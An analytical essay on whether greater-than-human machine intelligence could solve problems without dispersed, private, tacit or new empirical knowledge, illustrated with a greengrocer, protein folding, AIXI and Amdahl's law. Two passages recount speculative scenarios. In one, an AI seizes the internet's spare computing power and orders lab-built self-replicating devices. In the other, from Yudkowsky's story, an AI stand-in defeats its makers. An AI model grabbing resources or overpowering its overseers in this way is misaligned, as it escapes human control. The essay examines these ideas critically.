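# Can brainpower alone solve problems, or is dispersed private and tacit knowledge the real constraint?

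## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people would cause extremely rapid technological change. Some critics say the idea assumes that enough intelligence will solve any problem. They argue that much of the knowledge problems require is spread across many people, hard to put into words, or held in private databases, so a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still lack the knowledge to solve a problem. Defenders can reply that an intelligent machine would also be good at finding things out.

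A greengrocer deciding on a Friday afternoon what to charge for peaches illustrates both sides of the argument. She knows that the school round the corner closes early that day, that the café opposite has been buying less, and that her regulars tolerate expensive fruit but walk out over expensive bread. An economist who had read every book on pricing and never seen the street would probably set a worse price. But after two weeks behind the counter, with the till receipts and permission to try a few prices, the economist would close much of the gap. The larger argument is mostly about how much of the gap would close, and how quickly.

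Brainpower is the ability to reason from information, as distinct from having it. Hidden knowledge is whatever a solver needs to know that isn't in the records open to them. The economist has plenty of brainpower, and the grocer's advantage is nearly all hidden knowledge.

### Good's machine and Vinge's singularity

The reasoning behind the singularity goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

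Good's argument depends heavily on the premise that design is an intellectual activity. If designing a better machine also takes measurements, failed prototypes and the craft of the people who run chip factories, then surpassing everyone's intellect is not quite enough. Good himself thought the first step required more knowledge, since anyone who wanted to build an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

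The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that the coming change would result from the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He described four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

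Vinge expected rapid progress based on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, because each variation has to survive or die in the real world. People can model the world in their heads and ask "what if", so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

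When people imagine an outcome before acting, brainpower comes close to replacing observation. Someone who pictures a plank snapping as they cross a stream can avoid falling in. But the imagined plank breaks where a real one would only if the person already knows something about planks, and running the simulation a million times faster does not correct a mistake in it. Vinge had different reasons for doubting that speed was enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would produce any human insight.

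He also considered what other people know. Two of his four routes keep people involved, and he thought the internet, as a tool combining people and machines, might lead to the singularity first. His example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, whose "group mind" was already helping system administrators with computers too complicated for any one of them. In notes for a talk to librarians, Vinge (2011) counted writing and money among the older ways people have moved mental work outside their heads.

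### Whether proponents hold that thinking is enough

This charge has a fairly definite source in *Thinkism*, where Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in late 2008 that the notion of an instant singularity assumes "intelligence alone can solve problems". He cited a line from "Why Work Toward the Singularity", which held that humans too would probably overcome the difficulties if they had several centuries "to think about it". The essay came from the Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The LessWrong Wiki's draft outline *Singularity paper* lists it among the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders.

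That is weak evidence for such a broad charge. Kelly quotes the sentence without its context, so readers cannot tell which difficulties Yudkowsky meant. Scientists with hundreds of years to think about a problem would presumably also make observations during that time. Still, the wording emphasizes only thinking, and Kelly was right to notice that.

His other example is more revealing. An AI absorbs the internet's unused computing power within hours, works out in a few more hours how artificial proteins fold, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such molecules. The parcels arrive two days later, and the proteins, once mixed, assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced technology. The AI does act on the world, since it places orders, waits for the post and relies on the skill of laboratory staff, but it never learns from a failed batch. It makes every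 discovery by thinking, and the laboratories supply labour. Kelly's objection that discoveries of this sort need experiments, and that experiments take time, applies directly to this scenario.

In most accounts, however, the machine also gathers data, and sometimes the definition of intelligence requires it. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* starts from a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew from a collection of seventy others. By this definition, an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different environments. The agent does not fully know its environment at first and has to explore it. Sotala therefore treats an agent as more intelligent the fewer observations it needs to learn which of its actions will achieve its goals. Intelligence in this sense still requires observation,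 but a more intelligent agent needs less of it, as when a cleverer economist needs three days behind the counter instead of fourteen.

Sotala also grants that prediction has limits. Weather forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach because small errors in the starting measurements grow, and something similar would apply to forecasts about societies. But he argues that this doesn't show that humans are anywhere near the limit. He concludes only that nobody can rule out AI gaining significant real-world capabilities in a fairly short time, which is a much weaker claim than saying it could solve every problem.

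Popular writing expresses bolder hopes, but its claims on this point are not much stronger. An article in the magazine GOOD predicts that self-improving minds will cure human diseases, probably all of them, and colonise the galaxy at close to the speed of light, yet it concedes that a smarter mind working on humanity's problems "might not be able to solve all of them". A commenter in the forum discussion *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* comes closest to claiming that thinking suffices, saying that one could probably work out the physics of our universe from very little observational data, given lots of computing power and a built-in preference for simple theories. That still requires some data, and physics is a favourable case because the same laws hold everywhere. An observation made in one place is therefore evidence about physics elsewhere, but it isn't evidence about local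 facts such as what people on a particular street in Leeds will pay for peaches.

So the idea, as its proponents define it, does not include the assumption that critics attack, which is that intelligence makes up for missing facts. Yudkowsky describes the event as technology breaking the upper bound on intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) states the idea more formally in order to criticise it. His version has three components: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a break in human history. He chooses the general intelligence of self-improving machines as the quantity, and doubts that it would keep growing so fast. Neither version includes the assumption about missing facts. People add it when they argue from very intelligent machines to very rapid change in the world, and they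 can add it in two forms, one much stronger than the other.

The strong claim is that reasoning from existing records is enough to solve every problem. The weak claim is that a more intelligent reasoner also finds whatever knowledge it lacks, fast enough that the lack hardly matters.

The strong claim is false. A single problem whose solution depends on an unrecorded fact is enough to refute it, and the greengrocer faces several such problems in a morning. But none of the writers above makes the strong claim, though Yudkowsky's line and the protein scenario come closest, so refuting it does not weaken Vinge's or Sotala's arguments.

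The weak claim is the one worth arguing about, but it is imprecise because "fast enough" has no number attached. The protein scenario allows two days. Vinge wonders what the world would look like a month or two after the singularity, or a day or two, but he also says, more loosely, that developments once thought to be a million years off will likely come within the next century. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI can accelerate science and hopes that the acceleration will be significant, so he disagrees little with a proponent who would be content with a few decades, but enormously with one who expects results in two days. The weak claim also requires that the machine be able to get the knowledge at all, and quick thinking is of limited use when the person who has it refuses to share it.

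### Szabo on the passage between minds and machines

Anything a machine needs to learn from people has to get from their heads into the machine, and Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of smart contracts (agreements that software carries out), argued in a 2011 blog post that this channel is extremely narrow. He wrote that engineers could attach any number of sensors to computers and feed them stores of text such as Wikipedia, but almost all of that data was nearly meaningless to a computer. People, in turn, could make little sense of most software's output until somebody had reworked it for them. People already have great trouble passing on what they know to one another, and Szabo thought the trouble between people and computers was far greater. As evidence, he said that programmers spent most of their time on user interfaces and on converting data from one form to another,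 and much less on the inner workings of programs.

In the discussion under the post, Szabo took up an argument by the writer Timothy B. Lee against the idea that a machine could copy what it needs directly from the brain instead of learning it through conversation. Engineers build computers in layers that other engineers can understand, but the brain evolved without anyone needing to understand it. There is therefore no good reason to expect it to have a layer from which someone could read what a person knows.

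A machine might also learn without people, by practising in a simulated world, which is roughly Vinge's "what if" at speed. Szabo's reply was that such learning is only as good as the simulation, and that computers simulate most of the world badly. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms himself, programs that improve candidate solutions by variation and selection. By his count John Koza, a leading figure in that field, had about twenty useful inventions to show for about twenty years of work, largely in those parts of electronics that are easy to simulate. (The post also argued that specialised machines would always beat general ones, which is a separate matter.)

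The part about stored text no longer holds. Language models, programs trained on very large bodies of writing, now answer questions about what they have read, write software from a request in plain English and explain the result in plain English. Szabo's difficulty remains for knowledge that nobody has written down. A model can read everything the greengrocer has written, but that may be only a price list and some emails to her wholesaler. Turning know-how or local facts into a form that people can store, copy and use elsewhere is called codification. In 2011 the obstacle seemed to be that machines could not use codified knowledge, but by 2026 the harder problem is that so much knowledge has never been codified.

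### Four reasons why knowledge may be missing

Samo Burja's *Intellectual Dark Matter* describes knowledge that nobody can see publicly but that must exist, because institutions would fail without it, and divides it mainly into lost, proprietary and tacit knowledge. Burja was writing about institutions that already work, so everything on his list exists or once did. The question of what a machine could find out also involves knowledge that nobody conceals but that is spread very thin, and knowledge that nobody has yet. Lost knowledge can go with this last kind because someone has to discover it again, although they at least know that it can be done.

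The first kind is dispersed knowledge, which is spread over many people, none of whom holds more than a small part. For example, each customer knows whether she plans to bake at the weekend and wouldn't mind saying so, but nobody has added up the answers. Much dispersed knowledge is also local knowledge, which is what someone on the spot knows about particular circumstances of time and place. It is hard to collect before it goes out of date. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his knowledge problem on this, arguing that no single mind can have all the knowledge needed to run an economy. Whether cheap sensors and computing now make it worth bringing such knowledge to one centre is a question about this kind and has little bearing on the others.

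Knowledge may instead be withheld. A wholesaler knows the lowest price he would accept for a crate of peaches, and he has good reason to hide it from the greengrocer. Economists call this private information, meaning facts known to one party and not to others, whether or not anyone could write them down. A company's closed database is a larger example. A clever buyer can guess something from how the wholesaler behaves, but he can bluff, and he will bluff more if he suspects she is trying to infer his price. The arguments relevant to this case are about which incentives would lead people to share what they know and to do so truthfully.

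Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder can use but cannot fully state, even when she is willing to share it. The greengrocer can tell by pressing a peach with her thumb that it will keep until Monday, but if the economist asks how, she can say little more than "it feels right". Neither paying her more nor a court order would enable her to explain it fully. The dispute about tacit knowledge is whether a machine can learn the skill from examples, or from its own practice, without anyone stating it.

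Finally, the knowledge may not exist yet. Customers don't know how many peaches they would buy at a price no shop on their street has ever charged, so there is nobody to ask and nothing to copy. Someone has to put up the sign and see how many sell. Kelly's point about experiments concerns this kind of knowledge, and so does the opposing idea that a good enough reasoner, with the records of a thousand other shops, could guess the answer so closely that the trial would be a formality.

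## What can be reasoned out from existing evidence, and what needs new observation

Information theory, the mathematics of measuring information, sets a limit on what anyone can work out from a set of records. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

Suppose a fruit wholesaler has 1,024 crates of peaches and knows that exactly one is a kilo short. Identifying that crate takes 10 bits of information, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. The delivery records contain 6 of those bits, enough to narrow the search to a row of 16 crates, so the best possible guess is right one time in 16. A careless clerk who gets only 3 bits from the same records still has 128 crates to choose from and guesses right one time in 128. More brainpower could make the clerk up to eight times as likely to be right. But no amount of intelligence can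 narrow the search below 16 crates using the records alone, so getting the last 4 bits requires weighing some of the crates.

The limit applies to averages. Someone who weighs a single crate from the row might pick the short one and gain all 4 bits, but the chance of that is one in 16, and the average gain is about a third of a bit. In practice, the possibilities are also rarely equally likely. A wholesaler who knows that one grower often packs light already has some of the bits, but only because someone weighed that grower's crates before.

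Sometimes two scientific theories predict the same observations, and thinking harder about those observations cannot then show which theory is true. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives an example. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance physicists thought light travelled through, and did not find the signal they expected. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel, which would cancel the signal. In 1905, Einstein's special relativity explained the same result without the ether.

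When existing evidence fits several theories, a reasoner can still prefer the simplest one and work out which new observation would distinguish between them. Preferring simplicity can mislead, though. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, and they attributed the difference to an unseen planet near the Sun, which they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, since astronomers had found Neptune by similar reasoning. Vulcan does not exist, but astronomers could only learn that by looking for it.

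### Three frames of a falling apple

The bit limit would matter little in practice if people were using only a tiny part of the evidence they already have. Yudkowsky argued this in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at an Earth where the average IQ is 140. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a single grid, like one frame of a film. The next frame comes ten years later. Scientists use the time to work out what kind of world the frames depict, and the fifth frame looks almost exactly as they expect. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and humanity eventually defeats them. The humans represent an AI, and the aliens represent its makers.

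Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that there is a limit, and describes it much as above, but he objects that people who hear that a limit exists assume it must lie near what they are used to.

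Observation matters more in the story's plot than in its moral. Two theories survive a decade of study of the first frame. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in five dimensions, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by fixed rules. A planet full of geniuses cannot decide between them until the second frame arrives, when the first 128 bits settle the question almost at once. After the third frame, they have to make a major revision to the winning theory. Later they learn from the aliens' experiments by reading their physics papers. So even in this story the humans need new data, though Yudkowsky could fairly reply that 128 bits is very little.

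In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal took the apple claim literally and asked whether a machine that had seen only a few frames could assign a high probability to Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. titotal grants that the machine could learn a great deal from the first frames. It could infer solid, three-dimensional objects from the way patches of red shift between pictures, and with a third picture it could detect acceleration. After that the gains shrink quickly, and frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

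Newton's law holds that all masses attract one another, but a webcam cannot detect this attraction between apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of under three trillionths of a newton, which in a perfect vacuum would move each apple little more than a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that distance, apparently because of an error in converting force to acceleration, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. The camera records two apples falling side by side without drawing together, which on its face is evidence against mutual attraction. To keep Newton's theory, the machine would have to suppose that something about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apples lies outside the picture. A constant downward pull would be a much simpler explanation.

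Observations have to be fit for their purpose, titotal argues, and a scientist usually has to build something to get them. To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Astronomers needed long records of Mercury's orbit, and photographs of starlight taken during an eclipse, to tell Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's.

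titotal had also illustrated the post with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invited readers to deduce relativity from them. Both pictures came from computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that derived relativity from those images would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Yudkowsky's defenders have two good answers. The first is that a real photograph contains far more than a rendered apple, including shadows, sky, fringes of colour around edges and leaves moving in the background. The second comes from Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of reasoning Yudkowsky had in mind. Every computer program that might have produced the observations gets a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit of the program's length, and programs that the observations contradict are then discarded. The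 equations of general relativity are short to a mind fluent in the right geometry. By one guess they would take up less than a kilobyte, while a few photographs contain megabytes. A theory that also explained why apples, grass and light exist might save so much description elsewhere that it would get more weight than a special rule for falling fruit.

"Under consideration" then means very little, because Solomonoff induction has every computable theory on its list before the first frame arrives. The frames matter only if they change the weights. Suppose a constant downward pull takes 300 bits to write down, and universal attraction plus an unseen planet takes 500. The longer theory starts with 2<sup>200</sup> times less weight, and if both predict the three frames equally well, the ratio doesn't change. Defenders need other details in the frames to favour relativity, and nobody has shown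 that they do. Most of those megabytes would describe this particular apple, camera and lawn. We can't check by running the method, since no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full. Yudkowsky is probably right that people fall far short of the limit, but he has no calculation behind the figure of three frames.

### Models that have read only old books

Experiments with real machines are cruder, but they produce results. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The journal *Nature* later reported on several attempts at such an "Einstein test". 张 (2026) summarised the report in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

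Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on material from before 1900. He then described to it observations that had puzzled physicists, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also supplied the thought experiment about a lift that had set Einstein on the way to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed. It produced sentences that sounded like old physics but showed little grasp of how the phenomena were connected. Hla had also narrowed the search a good deal by choosing which observations to describe, since nobody in 1900 could know which few of thousands of oddities would matter.

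In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. They say such models could help answer Hassabis's question, but report no attempt at relativity. They did test whether talkie could learn to program from a few examples, though its training text predates digital computers. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, it correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

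Keeping later knowledge out of a historical model is hard. The model talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts get into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 does not reliably remove what it learned from later text, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Its footnotes add that even a correct answer about an event before the cut-off may come from a later account. If a historical model did produce relativity, researchers would therefore have to investigate at length whether its training data already contained the theory.

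Failure is also hard to interpret because these models are weak reasoners. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is weak by the standards of late 2026. Language models get much of their ability from the quantity of text they train on, and too little text survives from 1911 and earlier to train a strong one by current methods. The test was meant to remove knowledge while holding intelligence fixed, but at present it reduces both. The evidence available in 1911 was sufficient, at least for Einstein.

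In *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) stresses how little evidence Einstein had. Newton's theory worked extremely well, and Mercury's orbit was the one known anomaly. Zahavy concludes that general relativity cannot have come from finding patterns in large amounts of data. He argues that it took abduction, which means proposing a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling, and that the rest was deduction. He thinks a language model could do the deduction but is "structurally incapable" of the abduction. The history helps Yudkowsky's case more than it harms it, since it shows someone reaching a major theory from little data. But the data was scant only by comparison. Einstein had special relativity, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and experiments showing to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to being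 pushed, which a webcam could not have shown him. The failures of small historical models are weak evidence that language models in general can't do abduction, and AI's mathematical results since then, which need no laboratory, make Zahavy's claim of a structural limit look rash.

### Orbits that contained the answer

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment, in which the researchers knew exactly what the data contained because they had simulated it. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on the positions of planets in solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further on a small set of examples showing the force on a planet at each point of its path. A physicist who understood why planets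 move as they do would need only a few such examples, but the model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

The orbits held enough evidence to work out the law of gravitation, since Newton had obtained it from much the same material. The model used that evidence well enough to predict but did not find the law, much as Kepler described the planets' ellipses without the force that produces them. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, a news article on the study, Vafa explains that the team asked only whether models had moved from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they could.

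Within months there was evidence that they could. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the original model represented its data. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 slots and treated every slot as a separate symbol, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were no more alike to the model than two distant ones. After training on 20 billion tokens, the model still had only an imprecise representation of space. Gravity depends on the distance between two bodies, so a model that cannot measure distance accurately is unlikely to find the law.

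Liu and colleagues made three changes:

- They gave the model plain continuous numbers, so that nearby positions looked alike.
- They added noise to the training data, which taught the model to cope with its own small errors instead of letting them build up.
- They restricted how much of the past it could use. Newton's laws make a planet's next position depend only on the current one and the one just before, if the time steps are short.

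The model fitted an ellipse and continued the curve when it had a long stretch of past positions, but it developed an internal representation of the forces when it had only the latest ones.

So a better reasoner found a law of nature in the same kind of data from which a worse one had got only predictions, much as Yudkowsky would expect. The three assumptions are modest and might suit many problems, but the people who picked them already knew Newton's answer. A machine facing an unknown law would have to find suitable assumptions itself. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing this directly by putting AI systems into artificial worlds with hidden laws. If they succeeded there but still found no comparable new theories in real physics, the reason might be that the remaining theories are too complex, or that nobody can test them.

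### Where small errors grow

Even someone who knew all the laws of nature couldn't answer some questions. Sotala granted that this is true of weather. Weather is chaotic, meaning that tiny measurement errors grow quickly, and this severely limits how far ahead anyone can predict it.

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 1,024 times today's starting error. That takes ten doublings, or 20 days. To forecast 40 days ahead, the initial measurements would have to be 1,024 times more precise, because halving the error in every measurement across the whole atmosphere adds only two days. A superintelligence with a perfect theory of weather would beat today's forecasters, because part of their error comes from their models. But to improve further, it would soon need better thermometers and far more of them, which it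 couldn't get by reasoning alone.

Some things about a chaotic system are still predictable. For example, July in Leeds will be warmer than January. People can also sometimes avoid prediction by correcting course as they go, as they do when riding a bicycle, but then they have to keep observing.

Even perfect measurements would not always provide a shortcut to predicting what a system will do. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes what he calls computational irreducibility, where a scientist may know every rule a system follows and still have to apply the rules one step at a time to find out what happens. Faster machines help in such cases because the constraint is computation, but greater cleverness may not.

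### The calendar

Kelly's objection to what he called "thinkism" is mostly about time. He thinks believers in a sudden singularity confuse intelligence with work. Nobody could read every paper on past fission experiments and have a working fusion reactor a day later. Nor could anyone discover how cells age just by thinking about the biology literature, because cells have a slow metabolism that thinking faster cannot speed up. Kelly argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter would "know nothing new" without a collider. That goes too far, as the orbit experiments suggest, since smarter physicists would surely find something new in existing collider data, though it is much harder to dispute that they would eventually run out of things to find there.

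Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepted most of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but expected far more from AI than Kelly does. Economists reason that an extra farmhand adds little to the harvest when land is scarce. Amodei suggested asking similarly about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a bit more intelligence adds, given everything else a task requires. He listed five things that can limit how much intelligence adds. Events in the outside world take time, as when cells and animals grow. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, an example Kelly also used. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and habit. The laws of physics also limit what is possible. He expected these limits to hold AI back most at first, and thought it would find ways round many of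 them over time. He estimated that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

The effect of faster thinking alone is easy to calculate. Suppose thinking takes up 60% of a research project and waiting for experiments takes the other 40%. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take 40% of the original time, so it would finish 2.5 times faster. In general, if thinking takes a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, a formula computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. With *p* at 0.6, making thought ten times faster speeds up the project about 2.2 times, and any further acceleration can raise that only to 2.5. The limit depends heavily on the field, since it is 10 if thinking takes 90% of the time and 100 if it takes 99%.

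Amodei's estimate amounts to roughly a tenfold speed-up. A ten-year project might consist of six years of thinking and four years of laboratory work, done in eight rounds of six months each. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take four years. For it to finish in one year, the laboratory work would also have to take a quarter as long, so a tenfold speed-up depends on whether experiments can be shortened that much.

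A more intelligent experimenter would need fewer rounds. The wholesaler's clerk could weigh the 16 crates one at a time, which takes between eight and nine weighings on average. Or he could weigh eight together, see whether that half is light, and keep halving until he finds the short crate, which takes four weighings. With all 1,024 crates, halving cuts the number of weighings from about 512 to ten. This is the best answer to Kelly, because here intelligence directly replaces observation. But the clerk is missing four bits of information, and each yes-or-no weighing supplies at most one, so he can't do better than four weighings on average. Halving also requires a test that splits the possibilities evenly, and a biologist may not have one. If better choices cut the eight rounds to four, the project would go five times faster but still need two years of laboratory work.

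Another way to reduce the number of rounds is to do the experiments at the same time. With 16 scales, the clerk could weigh every crate at once and have the answer in one round, though he would use more equipment and four times as many weighings as he needs. According to 张, research groups are already exploring systems in which an AI chooses and plans the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results lead to new hypotheses. If that cut the imaginary project to two rounds, it would take one year, and the speed-up would reach Amodei's tenfold. But each round would still last six months. Similarly, running a trial on ten times as many patients tells doctors more precisely how many survive for five years, but they still have to wait five years to find out. Researchers can look for an early sign that predicts survival, such as a substance in the blood, but to know that the sign is reliable,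 someone must have followed patients for the full five years at least once.

The third way is simulation. A commenter on Kelly's essay pointed out that scientists already build "digital twins", detailed computer models of physical things, and that experimenting on such a model is thinking once it contains enough of reality. Kelly had partly anticipated this. He expects people to simulate whole cells one day and run the simulations fast, but someone must check them against real cells, which live at their own pace. Szabo's doubt about practice in simulated worlds applies here too. The apple in titotal's picture is an extreme example, because nobody could learn about gravity from software that doesn't simulate it.

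But scientists do not have to repeat the checking for every question. Once engineers have tested a model of airflow against real wings, they can try thousands of new shapes in it and build only the few best. Establishing the model takes time, but engineers can then use it to answer later questions quickly, as long as these resemble cases where it has proved accurate. Simulation therefore works best where the rules are well known and hold everywhere, and is little help to the greengrocer with prices she hasn't tried.

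### Protein structure

Protein structure prediction is the best real case for judging this question, and it was also one of the steps in the scenario that Kelly mocked. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The sequence is easy to read, but finding the shape by experiment, often by growing crystals and scattering X-rays off them, can take months or years for a single protein.

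In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. The competition it entered used structures that laboratories had only just determined and had not yet published, so the system could not have looked up the answers. DeepMind later released predictions for about 200 million proteins, far more than any laboratory programme could have measured. The scenario was right that a machine can work out in hours or less what used to take years in the laboratory.

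But DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 known structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. The system also used large public databases of protein sequences from many species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together over the course of evolution, so comparing the same protein in hundreds of species gives clues about which parts lie close together. That information was in the databases for years before anyone could use it well, and to that extent Yudkowsky's complaint about wasted evidence is fair.

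In principle, a machine might not have needed the archive. Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s showed that some proteins refold correctly by themselves after being unfolded. For those proteins, the sequence and the laws of physics determine the shape, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power could calculate it. Nobody has that much computing power, so AlphaFold 2 was trained on half a century of laboratory results instead. It also relies on existing records each time it predicts a structure. John Jumper and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2021 that its accuracy drops substantially when the databases hold fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein.

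## Whether ability comes from general reasoning or from accumulated knowledge

AlphaFold 2 succeeded partly because of a clever learning method and partly because of decades of laboratory results. People disagree about whether a capable mind gets most of its ability from general reasoning or from accumulated knowledge. If it's reasoning, a machine that reasons better could soon make up for knowledge it lacked. Otherwise, the machine would first have to collect or rediscover a great deal, however well it could reason.

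### Szabo's case for specialists

In the 2011 blog post where he described the narrow channel between minds and machines, Szabo took the extreme position that narrow programs would end up doing almost all intellectual work. If somebody did build a general intelligence, he expected it to lose badly to such programs in the market. He argued that machines had taken over intellectual work in small pieces, starting with arithmetic and moving on to tasks like accounting and typesetting. Each of those operations had grown exponentially for a time, but intelligence in general had not.

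In the discussion under the post he gave a mathematical version of the argument, aimed at an idealised general learner called AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes AIXI as an agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers the programs that could have produced its observations so far and, as in Solomonoff induction, gives shorter ones more weight. For each course of action, it takes the weighted average of the future reward these programs predict, then chooses the action with the highest average.

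Suppose AIXI runs the greengrocer's shop and only two programs are left. One is three bits shorter than the other, so it has eight times the weight. Both predict that peaches at the usual price will bring in £45 every Friday. At a higher price, the shorter program predicts £40 and the longer one £80. The weighted average for the higher price is (8 × 40 + 80) / 9, or about £44, so with one Friday left AIXI would keep the usual price. With ten Fridays left it would try the higher price once, because that day's sales would show which program was right, and it could then charge whichever price earned more. It would expect about £484 in total, compared with £450 if it never tried the higher price. So AIXI runs an experiment when it expects to earn more overall by doing so, and it doesn't need to be told anything about fruit to work this out.

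However, *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no computer can run AIXI. AIXI is supposed to learn to predict what happens to it in any world that a computer could simulate. If a computer could run AIXI, a simulated world could contain a copy of it, use the copy to compute AIXI's next prediction, and then produce a different outcome. AIXI would never learn to predict that world, even though a computer could simulate it, which is a contradiction.

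Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for *t* steps, so its computing time grows as *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>, doubling with every extra bit. A limit of 100 bits allows programs about as long as a dozen characters of text, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them a second would need roughly 40,000 years to check them all.

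A learner that already knows something useful about its surroundings can skip nearly all of this searching. Szabo concluded that the theory of computation proves for intelligence what Adam Smith and Hayek had observed about economies. Smith described how ten workers who divided the steps of pin-making produced thousands of times more than they might have made separately, and Hayek argued for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge.

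Szabo is right that a learner that assumes nothing faces an impractically large search, but a learner can assume things that hold almost everywhere, such as that nearby places tend to be alike or that a word usually means the same on the next page. Such assumptions greatly reduce the search without confining the learner to one trade. Smith also gives Szabo only limited support. His pin-makers could have learned other work, and he thought that a philosopher and a street porter differed mainly through habit, custom and education. His account explains why a general learner benefits from settling into one job, but it doesn't show that general learners lose to machines that could never do anything else.

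Some AI researchers make a similar case for specialisation. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single method of learning or search works best on every problem. They add that a machine with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. They also argue that human generality is an illusion, since even Magnus Carlsen, the greatest human chess player, is bad at chess by the standards of computers.

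Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and one of the group, quarrelled publicly with Demis Hassabis in December 2025, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis replied that his critics were confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these. This is true, but the energy argument treats tasks as if they had nothing in common, whereas somebody who can read contracts has already learned most of what they need to read recipes. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend building a machine that can quickly learn to beat people at anything important, and Szabo would surely have called that a general intelligence.

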